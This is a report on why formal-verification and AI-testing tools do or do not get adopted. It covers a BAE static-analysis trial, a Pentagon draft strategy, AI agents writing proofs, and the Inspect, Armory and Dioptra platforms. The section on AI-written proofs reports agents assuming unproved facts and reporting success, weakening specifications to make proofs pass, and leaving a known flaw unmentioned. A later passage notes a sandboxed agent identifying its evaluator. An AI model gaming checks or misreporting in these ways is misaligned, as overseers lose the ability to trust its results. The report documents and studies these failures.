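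The engineers found the vocabulary confusing and were used to thinking about test cases, not every input at once. They also had no requirements they could translate into annotations, because the documented ones described the whole system. Someone would have had to decide what each function was supposed to do.

Static analyzers needed no annotations, but they produced more than 160,000 detections, whereas Airbus's engineers had started with 467 when using Astrée. Most of the 160,000 came from IKOS, which uses abstract interpretation as Astrée does, and 40,000 concerned library code. At five minutes per detection, one person would need about seven years to review them all.

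The researchers also ran five tools on a short file with several known faults: reads and writes outside arrays, an unsafe copy of text into a fixed-size buffer, and memory that the program never released.

| Tool | Warnings | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck (not a formal-methods tool) | 0 | Nothing |
| Infer | 0 | Nothing |
| ESBMC | 1 | A possible null pointer in the text copy |
| Clang's analyzer | 3 | The unsafe copy and two memory leaks |
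| IKOS | 17 | Mostly possible accesses outside arrays, but no leak |

All five tools advertise detection of buffer overflows. An engineer who had tried only Infer might have concluded that the file was sound.

This was one team's experience. Li and colleagues did not establish how many of the 160,000 detections were genuine, and they considered only open-source tools, which excluded Astrée. They also do not report that the engineers kept any of the tools. Their recommendations are mostly inexpensive: developers should list the exact faults a tool detects, let users exclude library code, and borrow terms from ordinary programming languages. They also suggest that AI could write the annotations.

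### The Pentagon's draft strategy

In its report on the 2026 defense bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered a Pentagon-wide "comprehensive strategy for transitioning DARPA's formal methods research investments into production environments." On May 11, 2026, Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, presented the work so far. The slides (Shull 2026, *Provable Security*) mark the plan as "pre-decisional," so it may change.

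Shull named four barriers. Too few people in government and industry have the expertise, the tools are hard to fit into existing development work, and no clear policy rewards their use. The fourth is a "misconception" that formal methods cost too much and take too long. The slides give little support for calling this a misconception. They mention a 2025 assessment of one unnamed product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but give no figures. They list choosing measures of cost-effectiveness "relative to alternative security approaches" as a next step, so the Pentagon still lacks the comparison needed to settle the matter.

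Shull also counted "over 20 successful transitions" from DARPA to acquisition programs, the offices that buy and maintain military systems. These programs are a better destination than a test center, where some of the transitions in GAO's 2013 audit ended up. But the slides don't identify any of the 20-plus transitions or show whether anyone still uses the tools. Eight months earlier, Mills and colleagues had called DARPA's successes with the Army small and scattered.

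The most practical part of the draft is a ladder of five "ratcheting levels," which lets a program begin with cheap, largely automatic work.

| Level | What the contractor would deliver | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An automatically extracted description of the system's architecture | Know how the system is really built |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface | Keep malformed or hostile data out |
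| 3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole | Prevent corruption and leaks of data |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties | Check what matters to the mission |
| 5 | Full specifications, with proofs of security against defined threats | Prove that the system resists those threats |

The Orange Book required proofs only at its highest level, whereas each of Shull's levels yields a document that an official could require in a contract. The draft shares the Orange Book's main weakness, however, because nothing in it yet obliges a program to reach a higher level. The BAE trial also suggests that level 3 will be harder to define than it looks. If five tools give between 0 and 17 warnings on the same short file, a contract for a memory-safety certificate must specify which tool's results count and who decides that a warning is false.

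### Proofs written by AI

The best new evidence on cost comes from outside the Pentagon. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need for people to write the proofs by hand. In February, *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) noted that AI agents had built a 100,000-line C compiler for under $20,000, but AI could not yet prove it correct. By autumn, agents had written complete proofs about smaller but still substantial programs.

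At MIT, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed agents that verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Their proofs, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, cover the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of the processor. If a user types a command to print "hello world," for example, the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. At Microsoft Research, Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, had agents write both a small JavaScript engine and a proof that no input can crash it. The engine compiles programs while they run, and attackers often target this kind of compiler in web browsers. The proof does not establish that the engine computes the right answers.

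The third case comes from secunet, a German security company. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of cryptographic and network software that the company's agents wrote and verified. Most of the proofs rule out only run-time errors.

| Project | Code verified | Human effort | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | Two researchers, 6,058 prompts | 102 days; under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus cloud computers |
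| SafeJIT | About 6,500 lines | One researcher, 182 prompts | 29 days |
| Two encryption schemes and an SSH prototype at secunet | Part of a 78,000-line collection | About 16 hours of supervision | €150 in AI fees |

The seL4 team verified three lines per person per day. The xv6 team covered about 65 lines a day between two people, while also building their verification framework. The two projects verified different properties, so the ratio is rough, but the labor per line fell at least tenfold. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, based on one scheme that took a junior developer six weeks, compared with about six hours of supervision.

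Agents also did well at proof repair, the problem DARPA had set for PROVERS. Because the xv6 proofs concern the compiled kernel, any change to the source code can break many of them. The researchers moved to a new version 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took about 12 hours, in a case where both the specification and the code had changed.

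In the same year, AI agents also completed very large computer-checked proofs in mathematics. We can learn less about software from them, because a theorem's statement is usually settled before anyone formalizes it and stays the same afterward, while software changes every week and often has no exact statement of what it should do.

Proof still takes more work than some alternatives, even when a coding agent does it. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compared two ways for an agent to make a compiler's optimizations trustworthy. The agent could prove once that an optimization is always correct, or have the compiler produce a certificate that a checker inspects each time the compiler runs. The proofs took much longer to develop, and the optimizations the agent designed to be provable ran more slowly.

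The three projects also depended on people with unusual expertise. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about 160,000 words of prompts and designed the main layers of the proof themselves. When they gave an agent a problem they did not yet fully understand, it sometimes produced lemmas for days without getting closer to a result. On the fifth day of the SafeJIT proof, Ebner noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, a standard way to reason about one piece of memory at a time, and about 28,000 lines of proof had to be converted to it. An engineer on BAE's electronic warfare team would have had no reason to notice the omission. AI has removed much of the labor, but these cases do not show that it has removed the need for an expert. They are also not cases of adoption, because xv6 is for students, SafeJIT is a demonstrator, and secunet's SSH software is a prototype.

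### Who writes the specification

When a proof takes little effort, most of the remaining risk lies in what it proves. At secunet, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for SSH's encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the formula, and the team discovered the mistake only when the software failed to communicate with OpenSSH, an independently developed open-source program. Testing against published values revealed that the agent had also written a routine in an encryption scheme that was correct only for the smallest key size.

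Agents can also weaken what they are supposed to prove. An early secunet agent could not complete some proofs, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. On xv6, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. One theorem about recovery after a power failure was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded the flaw in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

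A proof also depends on a description of the machine. In SafeJIT, the agent's description of the processor left out the instruction cache and assumed that memory addresses would stay below a certain limit. The engine's code made the same two mistakes, so the proof succeeded. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to attack the assumptions, and it found both mistakes in minutes.

Outsiders have tested one such proof. According to Lean (2026), a presentation about the proof assistant of that name, an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That theorem covers only files that the program compressed itself, and a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes removing the proofs and documentation from the converted code and having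 Claude hunt for bugs. The passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026) reports two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One, which let an attacker make the program unavailable, "was a missing specification." The other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

One response is to let AI write the specifications too. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents working with almost no human help produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The method is useful for finding bugs but weaker as assurance, because an agent that misreads a requirement can write the same error into the specification, and a proof would then show only that the code meets the mistaken specification.

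People could instead review what the AI writes, but that is also a sizable task. The definitions behind the "hello world" theorem run to 4,627 lines, not counting the processor model, for a kernel of 6,657 lines. Some of these definitions describe standard devices, and later projects could reuse them. In its PROVERS work, Collins Aerospace (2026) is trying to make review easier by having language models generate descriptions of data formats, which are shorter and easier to inspect than the code that reads the data. BAE's engineers had asked for help with that kind of code.

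The Pentagon's first three levels largely avoid the difficulty, because memory safety means much the same for every program. Levels 4 and 5 require someone to state what a particular weapon's software must do. The people who know that are engineers like those at BAE, who found the specification languages hard to read.

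## Inspect and Armory: government tools for testing AI models

Nobody has a full mathematical specification for a language model such as Claude or Gemini, so evaluators mostly set these models tasks and score the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote a framework for this called Inspect and released it in spring 2024. Two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have since replaced their own tools with Inspect, and the US government's AI testing center uses it too. DARPA had already published a platform for testing AI models called Armory, and NIST, the US standards agency, had published one called Dioptra. No comparable organization is publicly known to use either platform.

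### One short evaluation

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation demonstrates the framework with the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one sample, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is the pantry, because she put it there. If the question were about Noah, the answer would be the bucket, and a model that tracked only the sweater's location would get it wrong.

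A researcher builds the evaluation from three parts:

1. The dataset is a table with a question in one column and the correct answer, or target, in the other.
2. The solvers are the steps that turn a question into an answer. In this example, one solver tells the model to reason step by step, the next sends it the question, and the last asks it to criticize its answer and improve it.
3. The scorer compares the final answer with the target. The model might reply that Hannah "would go back to where she left it, in the pantry," so Inspect asks a second language model whether the reply agrees with the target.

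The whole definition takes about a dozen lines of Python, and the researcher runs it with one command. To test another company's model, the researcher changes the model's name in that command. Inspect saves a log of each run, and a viewer lets the researcher read individual answers as well as the overall score.

Tests of agents also need a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model can act without harming the computer that runs the test. In a hacking exercise, the model might issue a command to list the files on a machine. Inspect runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the output, and the model then issues its next command. This continues until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect added sandboxes in June 2024, eight weeks after its first release.

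Errors in testing software can make its scores unreliable. In October 2026 the developers fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever routine text clean-up left the target empty. They also stopped Inspect from unpacking archives on the host computer when an agent in a sandbox could control those archives. Even a secure sandbox may not hide who is running the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

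### Who uses Inspect

UK AISI runs many of its own evaluations of leading models on Inspect. In those evaluations, the institute, rather than the model's developer, is using the tool. A developer could check a published result by running some of the more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. In-house adoption would mean that the developer's engineers write and run their own evaluations in Inspect.

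Public evidence shows that evaluators use Inspect. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, a METR engineer calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Apollo builds all its new evaluations on it. UK AISI adds that "other government institutions" have adopted it. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which describes Inspect on its website as the framework it "uses to run evaluations." CAISI also built a system on Inspect that searches records of past tests for signs that a model cheated, and used Inspect's standard agent in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model.

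There is much less evidence of adoption by AI developers. In 2024 UK AISI said that "frontier labs" were among more than 50 contributors to Inspect's code. The number of contributors has since passed 240. An engineer at a lab might contribute because colleagues use Inspect every day, or only to make the lab's models work with it. In December 2025 UK AISI wrote that "companies" used its tools and called the tools the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in the world, but gave no names or numbers. The June 2026 announcement names no AI developer, although mentioning a well-known user would have strengthened it.

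Inspect has therefore reached step 5 on the scale of outcomes, routine production, through its use at METR, Apollo and CAISI. It cannot have reached step 6 yet, because UK AISI still supports the software. Some of the work has moved outside the institute, though. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect at the institute, has founded Meridian Labs, which makes several Inspect extensions. Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals under contract to the institute, according to Jay, the collection's head of technology and standards.

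### Why METR and Apollo gave up their own tools

METR's platform, Vivaria, ran agents through a central web server. METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, shows that Vivaria was ahead in several ways. A researcher could return to an earlier point in an agent's run, change its settings and continue from there. A person could approve or block each action, and METR could set limits on an agent's time, cost and number of actions. But Inspect could run simple question-and-answer tests, which Vivaria was not built for. Inspect also saved its results as files that researchers could send to anyone, whereas Vivaria's users had to share a server.

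METR later announced in *Vivaria* that it was moving to Inspect and winding down work on new Vivaria features. It gave no reason, but the earlier comparison suggests one. METR had expected Inspect to add human approval and token limits soon, and Inspect now has both. As Inspect caught up, METR would have been maintaining a second tool that did much the same job. Even while Vivaria had more features for agents, METR had considered combining the two by turning Vivaria into a manager for many copies of Inspect.

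METR still had to build that manager. *Inspect Hawk* describes METR's current platform, Hawk, which uses Inspect for the tests and runs many of them at once on Amazon's cloud. Hawk isolates each run, handles the credentials for each model, restricts who may use which models and collects the results in a database. UK AISI had built similar tools for itself, and its 2026 playbook explains them and links to some of the code. Installing Inspect therefore gives an organization only part of what it needs for large-scale testing.

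Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial comparing Inspect with a framework that Apollo had built for itself and used for tens of thousands of test samples. Switching meant weeks of migration, new bugs and less control over the design. For example, Apollo preferred stricter checks on data types than Inspect made. But Apollo had found converting its evaluations for partners who used other software "quite painful", and it wanted the field to settle on one format.

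The developers' responsiveness also mattered. They often answered complex questions within hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo trusted the team to maintain the software "for at least a few years." UK AISI later wrote in a summary that Apollo had cited features it would have needed months to build, namely secure sandboxes and interpretability tools, but Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add such features. Apollo therefore chose Inspect partly because it trusted the team to keep developing it, so the quality of support mattered more than a list of features would suggest.

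### Armory and the end of GARD

Armory came from a DARPA program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which studied attacks on models that classify images, speech and other data. An attacker might change a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model classifies it as a yield sign. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* says that researchers often measured defenses in simplistic ways that might have little to do with security. DARPA therefore wanted a common platform for testing its contractors' defenses.

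Suppose Armory tests a model on 100 unaltered pictures of road signs, and the model correctly identifies 95. Armory then runs an attack that adjusts the pixels within a fixed limit, and the score falls to, say, 10. It then repeats the attack with a defense in place. One simple defense compresses each picture as a JPEG, which removes fine detail that the attack depends on. The score might then recover to 50. Attacks and defenses follow a standard format, so a researcher can replace one without rewriting the rest of the test.

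DARPA (2021) announced that Armory and other GARD tools were available to all researchers. Bruce Draper, the program manager, hoped that defenses would improve if researchers attacked one another's work openly, as cryptographers do. Two Six Technologies, the contractor that led Armory's development, published 45 releases. But its staff wrote most of the code, and the last change came in January 2024. According to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, only GARD's contractors should now use this version, and everyone else should use its successor, armory-library.

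Two Six designed the successor to be more flexible and easier to build into other software. The original started a set of containers from a configuration file, while an engineer can load the new version into an ordinary Python program. The Army paid for some of the later work. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* counts 73 code changes by three people in one year, but few outsiders seem to have adopted the tool. The same index shows 61 downloads in a month, and piwheels' *armory-library* dates all 12 releases between August 2023 and June 2024. The last was still current in spring 2026, according to DepScope's *armory-library*.

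The new version can load models from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, but its developers say it specializes in attacks that alter a model's input, and they list other kinds of attack as future work. Most of their examples involve images. The Army contract suggests that this narrower product still has a buyer, since armed forces use image recognition heavily. The tool is of little help for testing whether a language model can carry out a cyberattack.

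### Dioptra

NIST began open development of Dioptra in 2022. In Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), computer scientist Harold Booth presented it as a way to compare defenses across many attacks and datasets. Testing every combination of ten attacks, ten defenses, five models and four datasets takes 2,000 experiments, so Dioptra records the settings and history of each one and lets researchers repeat it.

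Dioptra left its test phase on July 26, 2024, with a new web interface and user accounts. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that the release met a requirement in the US government's executive order on AI. The order gave NIST a reason to finish the software but did not require anyone else to use it.

NIST still maintains Dioptra, which had reached version 1.1.0 by 2026. NIST's *Dioptra* proposes that developers, buyers and auditors could use it to test models, but names none who do. To set it up, a user downloads at least five container images, creates a deployment from a template, initializes it and starts the services, whereas Inspect installs with a single command. NIST's *Motivation*, the official rationale for Dioptra, still relies on attacks against "Predictive AI," chiefly image classifiers. CAISI, NIST's own center for testing advanced AI,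 used Britain's Inspect when it needed a framework for language models.

| Tool | Latest known release | Public evidence of outside use | Step supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | October 31, 2026 | METR, Apollo and CAISI run their evaluations on it | 5 |
| Armory and armory-library | June 2024 | A few hundred downloads a month; no named users outside funded work | 3 |
| Dioptra | Version 1.1.0, by 2026 | No named users | 2 |

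### What might explain the difference

Licensing explains very little of the difference in adoption. OpenUK, a British open-source organization, argues that Inspect's permissive MIT license made it easier for others to use and improve. That is plausible, but Armory has the same license. Dioptra's Creative Commons license, though unusual for software, also allows free reuse with credit.

The shift to language models is a better explanation. GARD's researchers built Armory for the models that mattered when the program began, and by the time it ended, much of the demand for testing had moved to chatbots and agents. Inspect came out just as governments and evaluators needed to test these newer systems. NIST's Dioptra left its test phase only three months after Inspect's first release, so coming too early was less of a problem for it than being designed for a different kind of test.

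But this cannot be the whole reason for Armory's decline, because another tool for the same kind of attack kept far more users. Armory takes its attacks from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD and later received DARPA support. Cloudsmith's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* reported about 9,400 weekly downloads of the toolbox in early 2025. Automated systems inflate such figures, and the counts for the two tools come from different services and dates, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. An engineer who wants only the attacks can use IBM's toolbox directly. Armory adds a standard way to compare defenses. DARPA needed that to judge its contractors, but most engineers probably didn't.

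Whether developers use their own tool also seems important. UK AISI's evaluations depend on Inspect, so the institute has a reason to fix it every week. Two Six needed the original Armory only as long as GARD lasted. But while daily use gives a team a reason to maintain its software, it does not give other people a reason to adopt it, and METR and Apollo abandoned their own tools despite relying on them every day.

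Frequent releases may have given them one. Inspect had 11 releases in October 2026 alone, nearly as many as armory-library has ever had, and they added support for new models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra. An evaluator that has to test a model soon after its launch can't wait months for an update. But users report faults and contribute code, so Inspect's popularity is partly why it releases so often. The pace can also cause problems, since four of those 11 releases included changes that could break existing evaluations. The developers warned that another would change the order of text and images in some prompts, so researchers who reran an old test might get a different score.

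UK AISI can test some models before their release, which may have helped its engineers learn early what Inspect would have to handle. This early access is less likely to have attracted users directly. Apollo does not mention it among its reasons for using Inspect, and CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented computers without needing anyone's permission.

Inspect also had no dominant competitor. AI developers had their own evaluation software, but Apollo considered Inspect "the obvious candidate" for a shared standard. Each organization that adopts Inspect makes it easier for other users to exchange tests, so a small early lead could have grown even against an equally good rival. According to UK AISI's list, groups such as Transluce now publish analysis tools that work with Inspect, and a new framework would initially lack them.

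Vivaria is the closest comparison to Inspect. It was also open source, dates from the same period and tested the same kind of agent, and its developers used it constantly. At least three remaining differences could explain why Inspect was adopted over Vivaria: its results were easier to share, it handled simple tests as well as agents, and its government team had time to help outsiders. Apollo's account supports all three to some extent, but METR doesn't say in its notice which of them mattered.

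## What predicted uptake across the cases

Taken alone, most of the other cases leave as much doubt about causes as METR's switch to Inspect does, but comparing them gives a better chance of identifying which features mattered. The tools that engineers kept using usually suited the code and processes they already had, and usually benefited whoever paid for the tools. Tools that faded often had impressive demonstrations too. This pattern comes from only thirteen tools or groups of tools, but broader studies provide a check on it.

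### Demand in DARPA's wider record

In 2015 GAO studied why some of the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had transitioned. It could not determine how many had done so, so it analyzed the documents of a random sample of ten and identified four factors that had helped. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. The other two, active collaboration with likely users and meeting clearly defined technical goals, appeared only once the work was under way.

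GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular milestone reviews, give program managers more training in transition, and publish more technical data from finished programs. The Pentagon rejected the last recommendation. It partly agreed with the other two but declined to carry them out, arguing that DARPA's director already took part in discussions of transition and that brief, tailored training suited managers who stayed only a few years. DARPA confirmed in 2018 that it planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as "not implemented."

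Demand would be a valuable predictor because a funder can look for it before spending anything, but the evidence for it here is thin. The ten programs covered many kinds of technology, and GAO identified the factors after it knew the programs' outcomes. The sample also included only completed programs, so it could not show whether canceled ones had lacked the same advantages.

Richardson avoided that last problem by following the 1991 programs from their start. Twelve of the 18 succeeded, far more than the quarter the researchers had expected. Of the remaining six, one was still in research. Three of the six had no clear objective, no written transition plan and little or no interest from the military services. A manager with no customer has little to plan, so the missing plans may have been a result of weak demand and not a separate cause.

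One of the six succeeded technically but failed for lack of demand. DARPA paid for a way to make diamond layers that carry heat away from electronics, and the price fell from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The military services declined to use the layers because they would have had to re-engineer existing systems to solve a heat problem that was not critical. The Navy's chief technology officer told Richardson's team that technical people wrongly believe "a perfect demonstration guarantees a transition," and that the biggest obstacle was usually the business case.

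Richardson also stressed the role of a champion, someone who keeps pressing for a technology's use. The diamond program was one of five that DARPA had designed to put technology into existing systems. The other four succeeded, and each had a program manager or contractor who pushed it, while the diamond program had no long-term champion. However, the researchers got much of this information from program managers, who had reason to credit people in their own position. In its earlier review of Pentagon transition programs, GAO found that many officials valued a formal written agreement that holds both the developer and the future user to their commitments.

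Success rates from other programs do little to help predict uptake. Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon's Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) reported that 22 of 44 projects in the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program had transitioned, while other defense programs often achieved 55% to 85%. The program awarded about 435 contracts from 11,000 proposals, so careful selection evidently did not guarantee a high rate. The programs also started with technologies of different maturity.

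### What practitioners report

Those studies cover subjects from armor to optical networks. The most detailed evidence on proof tools comes from *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025). The researchers interviewed 30 people who use deductive verification, which means proving that code meets its specification, either in a proof assistant or with a more automatic prover. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a success, a failure and the barriers to wider use. They excluded one interview because the person lacked relevant experience, then sorted the remaining 29 by theme.

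| Point raised | Interviewees, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Critical software is where verification is most useful | 22 |
| Verification requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automatic tools perform too slowly | 16 |
| Communicating with non-experts is difficult | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Verification is feasible only with well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Costs and benefits affect adoption | 10 |

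Brugger and colleagues derived four success factors from the interviews: focusing on the most critical components, starting early in development, using mature tools, and fitting verification into the existing workflow. They also named five barriers. Verification often costs more than it saves, specifications and annotations take a lot of work, and engineers need unusual expertise. Automation reduces the labor but can leave users unable to see or control what the tool is doing. Changing the code may also break its proof.

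Interviewees wanted verification to begin early, because programmers can then write code that is easy to prove correct, but they also preferred to verify stable code, and code is least stable early in a project. Amazon eased this conflict with proofs that usually survived changes to the code. AI agents may ease it further by repairing broken proofs, as they did for xv6. One interviewee expected AI to "change the cost-benefit landscape," and agents have since written proofs, which suggests that the expertise barrier is already changing.

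The counts include only people who raised a point themselves, and others might have agreed with it if asked. The sample also favors enthusiasts. Brugger and colleagues recruited mainly through professional contacts, and 17 of the 30 participants helped develop tools they used. Twenty-one worked in academia or the public sector, although 27 of the interviews discussed industrial projects. The study had no comparison group of engineers who tried a proof tool and gave up. The BAE Systems trial gives some evidence about engineers new to such tools, but Li and colleagues drew on feedback from a single team.

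Researchers had recognized part of the problem by June 2020, before AI could do much of this work. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) invited 170 prominent experts to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. About 67% agreed that most academics in the field put too little effort into usable, robust tools, and 61% said academics pursued novelty at the expense of consolidating existing results. Many blamed incentives, and 67 comments mentioned the lack of academic credit or of funding for industrial work. Yet the experts' most common research priority was more efficient verification algorithms (70%), ahead of usable tools (68.5%). The respondents were specialists judging their own field, so their answers are better evidence about the supply of tools than about what buyers wanted.

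The avionics company Rockwell Collins learned about fit by trying several approaches. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes seven trials there before the company joined HACMS. In the first, in 1993 and 1994, NASA paid specialists from SRI to help verify a microprocessor with PVS. The team wrote a mathematical model of the chip by hand, separate from the one the chip's designers used, and verification took 308 hours per instruction. On a second processor, it took 38 hours per instruction.

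The drop of nearly 90% overstates the benefit of experience. The team had specified the behavior of 108 of the first chip's instructions but proved only 11 correct, and the 308-hour figure is the total hours divided by those 11. The second processor was also simpler, and its designers had made it easy to verify. Experience still helped, since the team reused its libraries and proof strategies, and the chip's designers now knew enough to write the specifications themselves.

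In later trials Rockwell Collins stopped writing separate models. Its engineers already designed control software as diagrams in Simulink, a commercial tool, and generated code from them. The company and the University of Minnesota wrote a translator that turned these diagrams into input for a model checker. The engineers checked 563 properties of the software that chooses which information appears on cockpit displays, and corrected 98 errors in early versions. Once the translation took only minutes, the developers wrote their own properties and reran the checks after every design change.

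The Air Force paid for a more direct comparison on a drone's flight-control software. One team used a model checker and another wrote tests from the same requirements. The model checker found 12 errors and the tests found none, even though the testers spent almost 50% more time. This comparison is limited because the testing was not comprehensive, three of the errors came from unfinished features, and none of the 12 was rated severe enough to endanger flight. Miller was also describing an employer's own work and considered every trial a success. But the display engineers' daily use is good evidence that people without a background in proof will use a tool that accepts the designs they already make.

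### Thirteen tools compared

The external studies suggest six features to look for in the cases:

- **Need:** when the research began, an organization had a problem of its own to solve, apart from running the research program.
- **Specification:** someone had already settled what counts as correct, or it is the same for every program.
- **Fit:** engineers could keep most of their existing code, languages and working methods.
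- **Payoff:** the adopter gained certification credit, saved money or received some other benefit worth the cost.
- **Maintainer:** someone was paid to keep the tool working after its first research project.
- **Experts:** people who knew the tool well worked with the user's engineers or joined them.

In the table, "absent" means the public record indicates the feature was missing, and "unknown" means the record doesn't mention it or is too ambiguous to judge. The first seven rows are tools in routine use at some organization. The last six are tools that faded or have no publicly known routine use.

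| Tool | Need | Specification | Fit | Payoff | Maintainer | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 | Absent | Present | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Present |
| Astrée | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| CompCert | Unknown | Present | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Cryptol and SAW | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| seL4 | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Present | Present |
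| Auto GCAS | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Inspect | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Gypsy and the Formal Development Methodology | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Present |
| Ivory and Tower | Absent | Present | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Present |
| AGREE and Resolute | Present | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Present |
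| Assured Autonomy's toolkits | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Present |
| Armory | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Present | Unknown |
| Dioptra | Unknown | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Present | Unknown |

Fit best separates the tools in routine use from the others. Five tools in routine use had good fit and none of the others did, although half of the others have no clear rating for it. Airbus and Amazon could use Astrée and SAW on code they already had, but Ivory could not be used on existing code. The exception is seL4, which NIO adopted with the help of a large engineering team, showing that a determined buyer can make up for poor fit by spending more.

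Payoff looks almost as important. It was present for six of the seven tools in routine use, but it is marked unknown for five of the other six. People measure the benefits of tools they use, and sponsors have little reason to report that a tool saved no money. The one documented failure is the Orange Book. It offered a form of certification credit, but Honeywell decided that the top rating was not worth the cost of the proofs.

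The Orange Book also complicates GAO's finding about demand. The Defense Department wanted secure computers, but vendors had to pay for the proofs. Amazon and Airbus bore the cost of errors in their own code and could choose to pay to prevent them. Demand therefore seems to predict uptake best when the organization with the problem also controls the money. Demand can also arrive late, as it did for ACL2 after the Pentium bug.

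Five of the seven tools in routine use had a settled specification, compared with two of the other six. The importance of a settled specification probably depends on the type of tool. A proof cannot begin without a specification, but an Inspect user can write a question and its correct answer without defining everything a language model should do. Someone must still choose good questions, and a model that answers them correctly may fail on others.

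A paid maintainer did not guarantee users, as Dioptra shows. One may still be necessary, since no tool in routine use is known to have lasted without one. Four tools in each group had expert help. Research programs pay for such help, so most tools have it at first, but the table does not show who pays the experts later. Amazon kept working with Galois for years, whereas Ivory's developers seem to have had no comparable customer.

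Striking demonstrations did not predict adoption either. Ivory was in the same HACMS trials as seL4, and Digital canceled its VAX kernel after a successful field test. Free licensing was no better a predictor, since Armory was free and AbsInt sells Astrée.

### Two projects from outside the list

A list of predictors built from known outcomes should fit those outcomes, so it needs to be tested on other projects. NASA's DAIDALUS software helps the remote pilot of a drone stay clear of other aircraft by predicting their paths and showing which headings, speeds and altitudes would lead to a conflict. Researchers at NASA's Langley center specified its core algorithms in PVS and proved properties of them, and NASA released the software as open source in Java and C++.

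DAIDALUS fits the list of predictors well. Aviation rules require pilots to look out for other aircraft and stay "well clear" of them, but a drone has nobody on board to look, so drone makers and regulators needed a substitute. RTCA, the standards body behind DO-178C, worked out a numerical definition of "well clear." For larger drones in cruising flight, two aircraft are roughly in conflict when they are within 450 feet vertically and either within 4,000 feet horizontally or about 35 seconds from reaching that distance. NASA's researchers took part in this work, which put the people who knew the software in contact with its likely users. Manufacturers can add the DAIDALUS code to their own systems, and NASA has continued to maintain it.

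The list therefore predicts adoption. DO-365, RTCA's 2017 standard for drones that detect and avoid traffic, uses DAIDALUS as a reference implementation, a working example that manufacturers can compare with their own software. This is strong evidence that DAIDALUS influenced industry but weaker evidence that manufacturers routinely use it, because they can meet the standard with different code.

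DARPA's Crowd Sourced Formal Verification program tried to replace scarce proof experts with people playing games. In December 2013 it released five free games online. Software converted parts of real programs into puzzles, and the players' solutions became annotations for a proof tool. In one game, Xylem, players studied numbers that described how imaginary plants grew. If the numbers on successive days were 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 3 and 6, a player might notice that the second is always twice the first. Where the numbers came from a loop in a program, that rule might hold on every pass. A proof tool needs such rules, and engineers otherwise have to work them out by hand.

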